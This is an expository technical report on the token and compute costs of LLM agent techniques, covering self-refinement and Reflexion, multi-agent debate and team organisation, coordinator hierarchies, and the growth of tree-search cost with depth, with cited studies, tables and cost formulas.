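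### What later rounds buy

Self-Refine's average scores rose with each round, but by less each time. In one task, the model had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts. The score, averaged over three models, rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds. The rewriting prompt holds one draft with its feedback in the first round, two in the second and three in the third, so the gain per draft in the prompt fell from 11.3 points to 3.2 and then 1.0. In another task, making programs faster, 5.0 of the total 6.8 points gained came in the first round.

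A round of self-correction fixes an error only if the model changes its wrong answer and the new answer is right. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured these two steps separately on mathematics and science questions in *Detection Without Correction*. They counted any changed answer as a detected error, although some changes are random variation. When they asked models to review their own answers once, between 65% and 89% of the changed answers were wrong. The range was 53% to 94% when they included experiments in which several agents debated.

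GPT-4.1's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 66.5% to 64.5% when it reviewed its answers. It changed 21.7% of its answers, and about a third of those changes corrected a mistake. The corrections amounted to 7.4% of all answers, or 22% of those that had been wrong, a much lower success rate than on the first attempt. For accuracy to fall by two points, the model must also have changed about 9.4% of all answers from right to wrong.

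The paper also claims that fewer than 2% of changes affected answers that were already correct, but on these figures the share would be above 40%. The paper's count of changes excludes answers that the scoring program could not read, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

Extra rounds improve accuracy if the agent fixes more answers than it spoils. Most changes can come out wrong without preventing this, because replacing one wrong answer with another wastes tokens but leaves accuracy unchanged. Nilayam and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that extra rounds cannot improve expected accuracy as long as most changes come out wrong. In their own debate experiments, GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition mathematics even though 84% of changed answers were wrong. Most of that gain, 6.7 points, came in the first exchange.

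Simhadri compared retrying with two alternatives that use less compute or run more in parallel. In revision, the model reads the finished attempt in one extra call, without tools, and may correct the answer. In sampling, the agent makes three independent attempts, and the program either takes a majority vote or has the model combine them. Besides FEVER, the benchmarks were HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives accuracy and tokens per task.

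| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 | 75.7%, 3,720 |
| Revision | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 | 85.9%, 4,752 |
| Three attempts, majority vote | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Three attempts, combined by the model | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
| Reflexion, up to seven attempts | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

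Reflexion was the most accurate method on the two search benchmarks, but it used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt. Each additional correct answer took about 490,000 extra tokens on HotPotQA and 94,000 on FEVER. On GSM8K, each took about 22,000 with Reflexion and 10,000 with revision, which was also slightly more accurate.

These results overstate how well Reflexion would work in practice, because it used the correct answers to decide when to stop, and a real agent would not have them. Majority voting, which does not use the correct answers, achieved most of Reflexion's gain on HotPotQA with 60% of Reflexion's tokens. The remaining gap of 1.6 points is within the variation between repetitions. On FEVER, though, Reflexion solved 40 claims that no other method solved in one repetition, so retrying sometimes reached answers that three independent attempts did not.

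Unlike a coding agent that spends most of its money on re-reading, ClimateAgent's programming agent wrote more tokens than it read. Over five tasks, it made 56 model calls for 13 pieces of work, reading 607,000 tokens and writing 729,000, or 77.7% of the system's output. The written tokens include first versions and alternative candidates as well as repairs, so debugging alone accounts for a smaller share. Since output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens, shortening the error history would save less than having the agent edit a faulty script instead of rewriting it.

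A GPT-5 baseline without the repair loop wrote 176,000 tokens for the same five tasks, less than a fifth of ClimateAgent's 938,000. The benefit of the extra output depended on the kind of task. GPT-4o graded the reports on a 10-point scale across the full set of 85 tasks. On drought tasks, the baseline scored 7.87 and ClimateAgent 8.57. On cyclone tasks, which require outside software and many dependent steps, the baseline scored 0 and ClimateAgent 7.85. The repair loop alone may not explain these differences, because ClimateAgent also had specialised agents and looked up the valid options for each data source.

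Retries were also unevenly distributed. Li and colleagues list them for 25 tasks, with a median of four per task. Five tasks needed none, and one rainfall task accounted for 44 of the 144 retries.

### Self-judgement and external tests

Self-judgement works best when flaws are easy to see in the finished text, or when no test exists. A model can check a sentence against a list of required concepts more easily than it can include them all on the first attempt. In conversation, where there is no objective test of a good reply, Self-Refine raised GPT-4's preference score from 25.4% to 74.6%. Human judges also preferred the refined outputs to all of four independent samples from ChatGPT, so the benefit did not come only from producing more text.

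Self-Refine helped least with mathematics, raising GSM8K scores by at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain exceeded 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures in mathematics and programming and traced 94% to bad feedback rather than bad rewrites.

Simhadri's revision method gained 10.2 points on the same benchmark without outside help. The model was newer and could see the calculator results from its first attempt. The errors in the first attempts may also have been easier to fix, because Simhadri turned off the model's separate reasoning and limited each reply to 512 tokens. Self-judgement on mathematics can therefore help, but how much depends heavily on what the first attempt got wrong.

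External tests work best when they check exactly what the user wants and almost never accept a bad result. A formal proof checker comes close if the statement it checks is the intended one. Ordinary software tests are less complete, but the agent can still use them to decide when to stop. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, Reflexion solved 68% with tests, compared with 60% for a single attempt. Without tests it solved only 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when its program was correct and went on to break working code. With tests but no written reflection it solved 60%, so in this experiment it needed both to improve on a single attempt. The set is small, though, so 8 percentage points is only four problems.

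ClimateAgent's execution check catches crashes, but a script can run without errors and still produce scientifically flawed results. In one task on atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the system completed its report even though its map omitted the main band. Expert scores for reports in this area differed from the model judge's by 1.9 points on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.55 in the other five areas. Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the figures, since the model judge may give too much credit to coherent text.

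## How the cost of communication grows with the number of agents

Multiple agents can work in parallel, but each must read the others' messages to learn what they have done. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents. If the agents report only to a coordinator, it grows in proportion to their number.

### Forms of organisation

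*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents each attempt the task alone, and a program joins their results. In an orchestrated team, a lead agent hands out subtasks, reads the workers' reports and may then start another round. In an all-to-all debate, which has no leader, each agent answers, reads every other agent's answer and answers again until they agree or reach the round limit. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but some workers can also write to each other.

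The table shows an invented example. Each agent takes five steps per round, and every team except the independent one runs for three rounds. The orchestrator makes one call before each round and one at the end. The independent team needs one call to combine its results, and the debate ends in a vote, which needs no model call. The hybrid adds a fourth round, in which each worker reads a message from one other worker. A message counts once for every agent that reads it, because each reading uses tokens.

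| Form | Calls, 4 agents | Calls, 10 agents | Messages, 4 agents | Messages, 10 agents | Longest chain of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21 | 51 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Orchestrated | 64 | 154 | 24 | 60 | 19 |
| All-to-all debate | 60 | 150 | 24 | 180 | 15 |
| Hybrid | 84 | 204 | 28 | 70 | 24 |

A single agent working for one round would make five calls. In every type of team, the number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The number of messages does too, except in the debate, where going from 4 agents to 10 multiplies the messages by 7.5. The longest chain of calls, which sets the minimum waiting time, does not depend on the number of agents.

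### What a debate costs

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for fairer comparisons between teams and single agents, derives the computational cost of a debate in samples, where one sample is one answer from one agent working alone.

Suppose a sample takes c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. A debate among K agents over T rounds takes KT calls. Each call reads the prompt and writes an answer, so this part costs KT samples. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the round before. With K agents and T − 1 such rounds, that adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing by the size of a sample, c + ℓ, and writing r for the answer's share of it, ℓ/(c + ℓ), gives

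cost = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

If the program instead sends each agent the full transcript, an agent reads K answers in round 2, 2K in round 3, and so on. Over the whole debate that comes to KT(T − 1)/2 answers for each of the K agents, so

cost = KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r

With prompts and answers of equal length, r is 0.5, and the costs in samples are as follows.

| Debate | Agents read the last round | Agents read everything |
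|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 3 rounds | 35 | 52.5 |
| 10 agents, 3 rounds | 120 | 180 |
| 5 agents, 6 rounds | 80 | 217.5 |
| 10 agents, 6 rounds | 285 | 810 |

Doubling the number of agents in a three-round debate multiplies the computation by 3.4, whether the agents read only the last round or all previous rounds. With five agents, doubling the number of rounds multiplies it by 2.3 if the agents read only the last round, but by 4.1 if they read all previous rounds, because the history they reread grows with each round. A single agent's computation grows with the square of its number of steps for the same reason.

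The squared term matters less when the prompt is long compared with the answers. At r = 0.1, a three-round debate that passes on only the previous round's answers uses the equivalent of 19 samples with five agents and 48 with ten, about 2.5 times as many. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran such a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It used 19,571 tokens per question, or about 22 samples. The first formula gives the same figure when r is about 0.18.

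The price of a debate grows more slowly than its token count because the messages agents read from each other are billed as input, which is cheaper than output. With prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, at Claude Fable 5.2 prices without caching, the five-agent debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples but costs only as much as 22, and the ten-agent debate costs as much as 60 samples rather than 120.

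Caching can reduce this further if all the agents receive an identical transcript. Ten agents that each read the ten answers from the last round process 100,000 tokens, which costs 80 cents without caching. If the first agent's call writes the transcript to the cache and the other nine read it, the cost falls to about 12 cents. The write costs 10 cents, assuming cache writes are priced at 1.25 times the input rate, and the nine reads cost about 2 cents in total, because Fable 5.2's cache reads cost a fortieth as much as new input. However, any instructions that differ between agents must come after the transcript, and the other calls can't begin until the first has processed it.

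### What happens in working teams

The formulas assume that every agent does the same amount of work in every round. Kim and colleagues measured how much work teams actually do by counting turns, which are roughly equivalent to steps. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and a form of organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

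| Form | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| All-to-all debate | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrated | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to these averages, in which n agents take 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns. On this curve, going from three agents to six multiplies the number of turns by 2.9.

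The exponent is easy to over-interpret because the fit combines differences in team size with differences in organisation. For three agents the curve gives about 24 turns, but at that size the independent team took 11.4 and the debate 26.1, so organisation alone can more than double the number of turns. The curve therefore doesn't show how turns would grow if agents were added to a debate or an orchestrated team and nothing else changed. Kim and colleagues' figure of 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation from this curve.

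Kim and colleagues' "coordination overhead" is the percentage of extra turns, which was 515% for the hybrid, although the paper once describes it as a token budget. The teams and the single agent had the same allowance of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per task. A single agent could therefore use about 670 reasoning tokens per turn, and the hybrid only about 110. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too few tokens for reasoning.

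In the same study, the single agent's success per thousand tokens was five times the hybrid's. The two solved about the same share of tasks, which implies that the hybrid used about five times as many tokens. Their reasoning tokens were matched, so the count must include other tokens, perhaps from text that agents re-read.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) measured how token use changed with the number of agents. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, running a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, reached a minimum at about eight agents on most tasks, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call that point the optimal population.

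Total tokens rose with every increase in team size. The customer pays for all the agents, so a larger team costs more even if the average per agent falls. A falling average means only that the total is growing more slowly than the team.

A simple model explains the shape of the curve. Suppose a task uses *F* tokens however many agents there are, for work such as writing the specification, plus *a* tokens for each agent and *bn*² tokens for communication among *n* agents. The total is *F* + *an* + *bn*², so the average per agent is *F*/*n* + *a* + *bn*, which is lowest when *n* = √(*F*/*b*). With invented values of 64,000 for *F*, 10,000 for *a* and 1,000 for *b*, the average is lowest with eight agents.

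| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 8 | 26,000 | 208,000 |
| 32 | 44,000 | 1,408,000 |

In this model, a larger fixed overhead means that tokens per agent are lowest at a larger team size, even if communication uses no fewer tokens. Eight is therefore a poor general rule for team size. Faster or better results would be a better reason to add agents, but tokens per agent don't measure speed or quality.

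*Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and two co-workers, 2026) measured the share of tokens used by each kind of work in ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company. Its agents play roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester, and talk in pairs. On 30 small programming projects with GPT-5, code review, in which the programmer and the reviewer pass the code back and forth, took 59.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 8.6% for writing the first version.

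Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, which is weak evidence for the "communication tax" that Salim and Khatoonabadi infer from it. At current prices, where output costs five times as much as input, input would be only about 19% of the bill even without caching. Single coding agents also have a much higher ratio of input to output. In the developer logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median call had over 500 times as much input as output. Salim and Khatoonabadi didn't run a single agent on the same projects, so their study can't separate the tokens used for communication from those used to review code, which a lone agent would also have to do.

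### Whether the extra spending pays

The effect of a team on accuracy varies widely with the task. Kim and colleagues found the largest gain on Finance Agent, a financial analysis benchmark, where the orchestrated team solved 63.1% of tasks and the single agent solved 34.9%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. They found the largest loss on PlanCraft, where an agent plans how to make objects in Minecraft. The independent team solved 17.0% of tasks and the single agent solved 56.8%, a relative drop of 70%.

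The records of individual runs suggest why. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone to the crafting grid and craft the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent, checking the inventory to another and crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, since any agent could look up the recipe instantly and see the inventory. In the financial tasks, by contrast, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the effects on operations, and none of them needed the others' results until the end.

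On the other four benchmarks, the best team improved on the single agent by at most 9%, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, every kind of team did worse. Kim and colleagues found that teams rarely helped where the single agent already solved more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted the outcome in 94% of the model and benchmark combinations used to check it, though there were only 16 of these, with 20 tasks each. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Adding agents did not reliably improve the best results either. In tests with teams of up to nine, results with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven agents, and the debate with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

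Many studies compare a team of agents with a single answer from one agent, so a team that makes 15 calls may win only because it had 15 attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies using a stricter, deliberately asymmetric rule. Communication counts as having helped only if the team beats a baseline that used at least as much compute, and as not having helped if a baseline matches the team without using more compute.

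Of 516 team configurations, 356 failed to beat a baseline that used no more compute than they did, 51 beat a baseline that used at least as much, and the results for the other 109 were inconclusive. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that either took several samples or had a matched compute budget. Teams beat a single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a vote over several samples. Many of those 53 advantages were small enough to have been due to chance.

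In one of the nine studies (Choi et al., 2025), five agents answered separately and then debated. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and the debate reached 71.5%, but a vote over the agents' first answers, before any of them had read another's, reached 74.7%. Stopping after the first round and taking that vote would have given higher accuracy with less computation.

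The average across the nine studies is less informative than this example because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies rather than sampling the literature, and six of them were designed as sceptical audits. The gap also shrank to 1.2 points in the comparisons that explicitly matched a resource.

In theory, debate should help little when all agents have the same material. A message can contain no information about the answer beyond what was in the material its writer read, so a perfect reader of that material would learn nothing from the messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information to it. Tran and Kiela (2026) use the same theorem in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to argue that a single agent with the full context has the advantage over agents that see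 only each other's summaries.

However, language models sometimes misread text, and they often do better when they use more computation on it. Debate is one way to do this, but experiments are needed to show whether it works better than longer reasoning or voting.

Tran and Kiela tested single agents and five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens. The table shows average accuracy over two benchmarks and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, and workers solve them one after another.

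| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

On average, the teams clearly beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent's accuracy stopped rising at about 2,000 tokens, and by 10,000 debate was almost as accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, debate beat the ordinary single agent at every budget, but asking the single agent to consider different interpretations before answering closed much of that gap.

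The budget capped only thinking tokens, not the prompts and messages that the teams also had to read. The single agents also usually used less of their budget than the teams did. With equal budgets, the teams therefore still used more tokens in total.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the sequential team got wrong, while the reverse was true for 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question.

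Tran and Kiela also corrupted the context to see when the single agent would lose its advantage. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead. A team may therefore be worth the extra computation when the material is badly corrupted.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the benefit of exchanging messages from the benefit of making extra attempts. They ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds and took a vote. Each agent read the other nine agents' answers in the debate condition and reviewed only its own in the self-correction condition. The benchmarks were GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkward numbers, and a set of difficult university-level questions that they call MMLU-Hard.

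| Benchmark and model | One call | Debate | Self-correction | Tokens in debate relative to self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 2.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
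| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 2.7 |

Debate was never more accurate than self-correction, though the two differences for Llama could be due to chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and almost all of the extra tokens were input. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, the two conditions had about the same number of output tokens, but debate had five times as many input tokens.

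These token counts appear to cover only the third round. The extra reading comes to 130 to 142 tokens for each of the 90 messages in a round, close to the program's 140-token limit on the reasoning in each message. Since the first round is the same in both conditions, the ratio over the whole run would be lower, perhaps 1.8 to 2.6.

In a further condition, the agents read other agents' answers to unrelated problems. They did better than in the real debate in five of the six cases, so reading messages about the problem itself brought no visible benefit. The messages were very harmful with Ministral on GSM-Hard, where an agent that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others. At least one agent had the right answer on 53% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Agents also tend to agree too early, which matters for deciding when to stop them.

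Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number of answers each Qwen agent read from nine to two. With that number fixed, the total number of answers read grows in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square. Debate still did not outperform self-correction. These results apply to small models without assigned roles.

Messages can help more when the agents hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a puzzle in which each of five agents saw only some of the clues, and the clues that all five saw pointed to the wrong one of four candidates. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among agents that could not communicate, which used nearly the same number of tokens. But random guessing would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the clues in its context scored 92.5% with 777 tokens, a thirtieth of what the debate used.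 The agents in the debate mentioned all of their unique clues in only 6% of the puzzles.

### Dividing the work so that agents need few messages

Using a team of agents is most justified when the material does not fit in one context, or when one agent would take too long to gather it. In 2025, Anthropic built a research system for such tasks, in which a lead agent divides a question among workers that search in parallel. In one test, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by splitting the list among its workers, while a single agent failed using slow, sequential searches.

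According to Anthropic figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic did not report how a single agent would have done with four times its usual token budget. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's view that much of the advantage comes from the additional computation. In the search for board members, though, it is not obvious that one agent searching for longer would have used that computation equally well.

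Dividing a long task among several workers can even reduce the total cost, because each worker re-reads only its own history. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, with cache reads at a tenth of the input price, the single agent's input cost the equivalent of 1.22 million full-price tokens. Four workers with the same starting prompt, each taking 25 of those steps, would use the equivalent of 0.48 million in total. Each worker could take up to 45 steps, or 180 in total, before the team became more expensive than the single agent. These figures apply only if the four parts are independent, and they exclude the cost of combining the results.

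A single side task can justify a worker too. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-service agent that needs one fact from a long order history. A worker reads the whole history and returns only the relevant 50 to 100 tokens. In the 100-step run, the 30,000-token file added the equivalent of 300,000 full-price tokens. If a worker with its own 5,000-token prompt read the file and sent back 100 tokens, the file would add only about 36,000, not counting output. Anthropic recommends using a worker when the subtask produces more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when the instructions can define exactly what to extract.

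When workers report to a coordinator, the coordinator's context window limits the size of the team. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) write this limit as Nm ≤ W, for N workers that each send m tokens to a coordinator with a window of W tokens. GPT-6 Astra's window would hold at most 525 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A larger team needs several levels, with workers reporting to coordinators that report to a lead agent.

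Suppose 10,000 workers each send one such report to one of 100 coordinators, and each coordinator sends a report of the same length to the lead agent. The 101 readers process 20.2 million tokens, which would cost about $200 at GPT-6 Astra's input price. If the workers all read one another's reports instead, they would process 200 billion tokens, which would cost about $2 million per exchange. That exchange would also be impossible, because each worker would need a context window of 20 million tokens.

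Extra levels save reading but can lose information, because each coordinator summarises what it received. Liu and colleagues model this with yes-or-no questions and majority votes. If workers are slightly better than chance and err independently, a majority vote over three reports multiplies their advantage over chance by about 1.5, but misreadings reduce it again. If a coordinator misreads more than about 17% of reports, the advantage shrinks at every level, and a deep enough hierarchy does no better than guessing. The limit falls to 10% if the workers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as can happen when they all run on the same model. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations built on its own assumptions, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for real teams.

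Ten agents form 45 pairs that could exchange messages, but they need only ten links if every message goes through a coordinator. Wu and colleagues tested a coordinated team on five web applications, where it completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for the coding agent Claude Code. The team took 34% longer but used almost the same number of tokens, so a coordinator can keep a team's token use close to that of a single agent.

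Coordinators save the most computation when they can accept a result without reading how a worker produced it. Formal mathematics comes closest to this. A proof of a large theorem divides into lemmas, which are smaller statements that later steps rely on. Once an agent has proved a lemma and a proof checker has accepted it, the other agents need only its statement, however long the proof is. They don't have to debate whether the lemma is right, and if an attempt fails, only the agent that made it has used computation on it.

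The largest teams of 2026 worked on problems of this kind. *Live Science* reported in September that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they used about 100 years of agent time. On the same assumption, the 1,000 Anthropic agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used up to 30,000 agent-hours, and the earlier team of dozens used between about 6,000 and 25,000, if "dozens" means 24 to 96 agents. The larger team was faster but probably did more work in total.

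Checking each part of a task doesn't show whether the task was divided correctly. If the lead agent states a lemma that is true but useless, a worker can prove it and still contribute nothing. Dividing software work is harder because one agent's change to a shared file or data format can break what another has just tested, and the agents have to exchange messages to prevent this. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a task. In 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* advised against using teams when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and said that most coding tasks are less suitable for teams than research is.

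## Why tree search can grow exponentially with depth

A tree search tries several ways of doing the same part of a task, whereas a team of agents divides the task into parts. If an agent follows five options at every step, it has five partial paths after one step, 25 after two and about 9.8 million after ten. Practical programs avoid this by exploring only some of the paths, within a budget that the user sets. The number of model calls then no longer grows exponentially, but the chance of finding a good path within the budget can shrink exponentially with depth.

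### How Monte Carlo tree search works

In a search tree, the root is the start of the task, each node is a state the agent can reach, and each branch is a step from one state to the next. The branching factor is the number of alternatives the program tries at each node, and the depth is the number of steps from the root to the end of a path.

Monte Carlo tree search uses sampling to decide which parts of the tree to explore. It began in programs that play the board game Go, according to *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATS, the best-known version for LLM agents. Each node in LATS holds the task, the actions taken so far and their results.

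An iteration begins with selection. The program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

until it reaches a node without children. Here V(s) is the average value of child s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to it, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent p, and w is a weight, which Zhou and colleagues usually set to 1. UCT stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The first term favours children that have done well, and the second favours those with few visits. Suppose a parent has had ten visits, eight to a child with an average value of 0.7 and two to a child with an average of 0.4. Their UCT values are 1.24 and 1.47, so the program goes to the child that looks worse, because two visits are too few to rule it out.

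In the next step, expansion, the model proposes several actions, the agent carries out each one, and the results become new children. The model then scores each child. LATS combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action, since actions it proposes repeatedly tend to be better.

In the simulation phase, the program continues from the best child, expanding and scoring at each level until the path ends. It then updates the visit count and average value of every node on the path. If the path failed, the model also writes a reflection for later iterations. The search stops when a path succeeds or the iterations run out.

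### Counting the calls

Selection and updating are simple arithmetic and need no model calls. On HotPotQA, Zhou and colleagues used five children per node and a maximum depth of seven. An iteration that starts at the root and runs to full depth makes 71 calls: 35 to propose actions, 35 to score them and one to reflect on a failure. With a limit of 50 iterations, a search can make at most 3,550 calls. Most searches make fewer, because later iterations start further down the tree and the search ends at the first success, which it reached after about 67 nodes on average.

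*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a different version of LATS, in which the program completes a path from every new child without scoring the steps in between. With the same depth and number of children, a full iteration makes 35 calls. The guide suggests 50 to 200 iterations, or up to 7,000 calls. This search chooses only the next action, so an agent that searches again before every step must repeat these calls each time.

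At each level, beam search proposes several continuations of each partial path and keeps only the best, up to a fixed number called the width. It therefore makes at most width × branching factor × depth calls to propose steps. The table compares the methods with five options per node. It leaves out scoring, which would double the beam and Monte Carlo figures if every option needed its own call.

| Method | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
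|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 3,905 | 12.2 million | 119 trillion |
| Beam search, width 4 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Monte Carlo, 50 iterations, each run to the end | 1,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Monte Carlo, 50 iterations, no simulation | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Only exhaustive search grows exponentially here. With the earlier example's prompt of 5,000 tokens and 2,000 more per step, its calls at the tenth level alone would use 225 billion input tokens. Even if all of those tokens were cached, they would cost about $225,000 at GPT-6 Astra's cache price of $1 per million.

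The last row doesn't depend on depth, because each iteration expands one node. But in a tree of depth 20, following a single path to the end takes 20 of the 50 expansions, which leaves only 30 for all the alternatives.

### Where the growth comes from when the budget is fixed

Suppose the model picks the right step with probability 0.8, one wrong step ruins the whole path, and the program can check a path only once it is complete. The chance that all steps of a ten-step path are right is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so the agent needs about 9 full attempts on average. At depth 20 it needs about 87, and at depth 30 about 808.

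A limit of 50 attempts caps the compute used on each task, but the success rate falls from 99.7% at depth 10 to 44% at depth 20 and 6% at depth 30. Most of the growth therefore appears in compute per solved task rather than compute per task.

If the program could judge each step perfectly, it would retry a wrong step immediately and keep everything before it. Each step would take 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so a path of 30 steps would need about 38 step attempts. If the program can't judge partial paths, it needs the 808 full attempts, which contain about 24,000 step attempts.

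Most real checkers fall between these extremes. In the middle rows of the next table, the program retries each step until the checker accepts it, and the program restarts from the root if the final result is wrong. "90% accurate" means the checker accepts 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones.

| Step checker | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 30 | Depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 1,735 | 24,000 | 490 billion |
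| 60% accurate | 83 | 780 | 5,500 | 880 million |
| 90% accurate | 18 | 47 | 92 | 2,100 |
| Perfect | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 125 |

*Average number of step attempts needed to find a correct path*

With the 90% checker, 97.3% of accepted steps are right. The number of full attempts still grows exponentially, but it rises tenfold only every 84 steps, compared with about every 10 steps without a checker. The checker's accuracy thus determines whether cost looks roughly linear or grows steeply over the depths an agent actually has to search.

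The program can avoid most of the growth without judging every step. With a reliable test after every ten steps, the 30-step task becomes three searches of depth 10. These need about 280 step attempts in total, because the attempts for each search add up instead of multiplying.

These numbers hold only if there is one right path and the agent can't recover from an error. If several paths work, or the agent can repair a mistake later, the chance of success is higher than 0.8 to the power of the depth. But if there is a point where the model never proposes the right step, extra attempts won't help.

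### What the theory of search proves

Theory shows that no search method can avoid exponential growth in general. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, studied planning with a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a possible next state. Their algorithm tries each of k actions C times at every node, down to depth H, then works back up to find the best first action. Its running time is of order (kC)^H, regardless of how many states the world contains.

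The factor C matters for agents because the same action can give different results, such as when a test fails at random. With two actions and three samples of each, a tree of depth 10 has about 60 million leaves. If each action had the same result every time, one sample would be enough and the tree would have 1,024 leaves.

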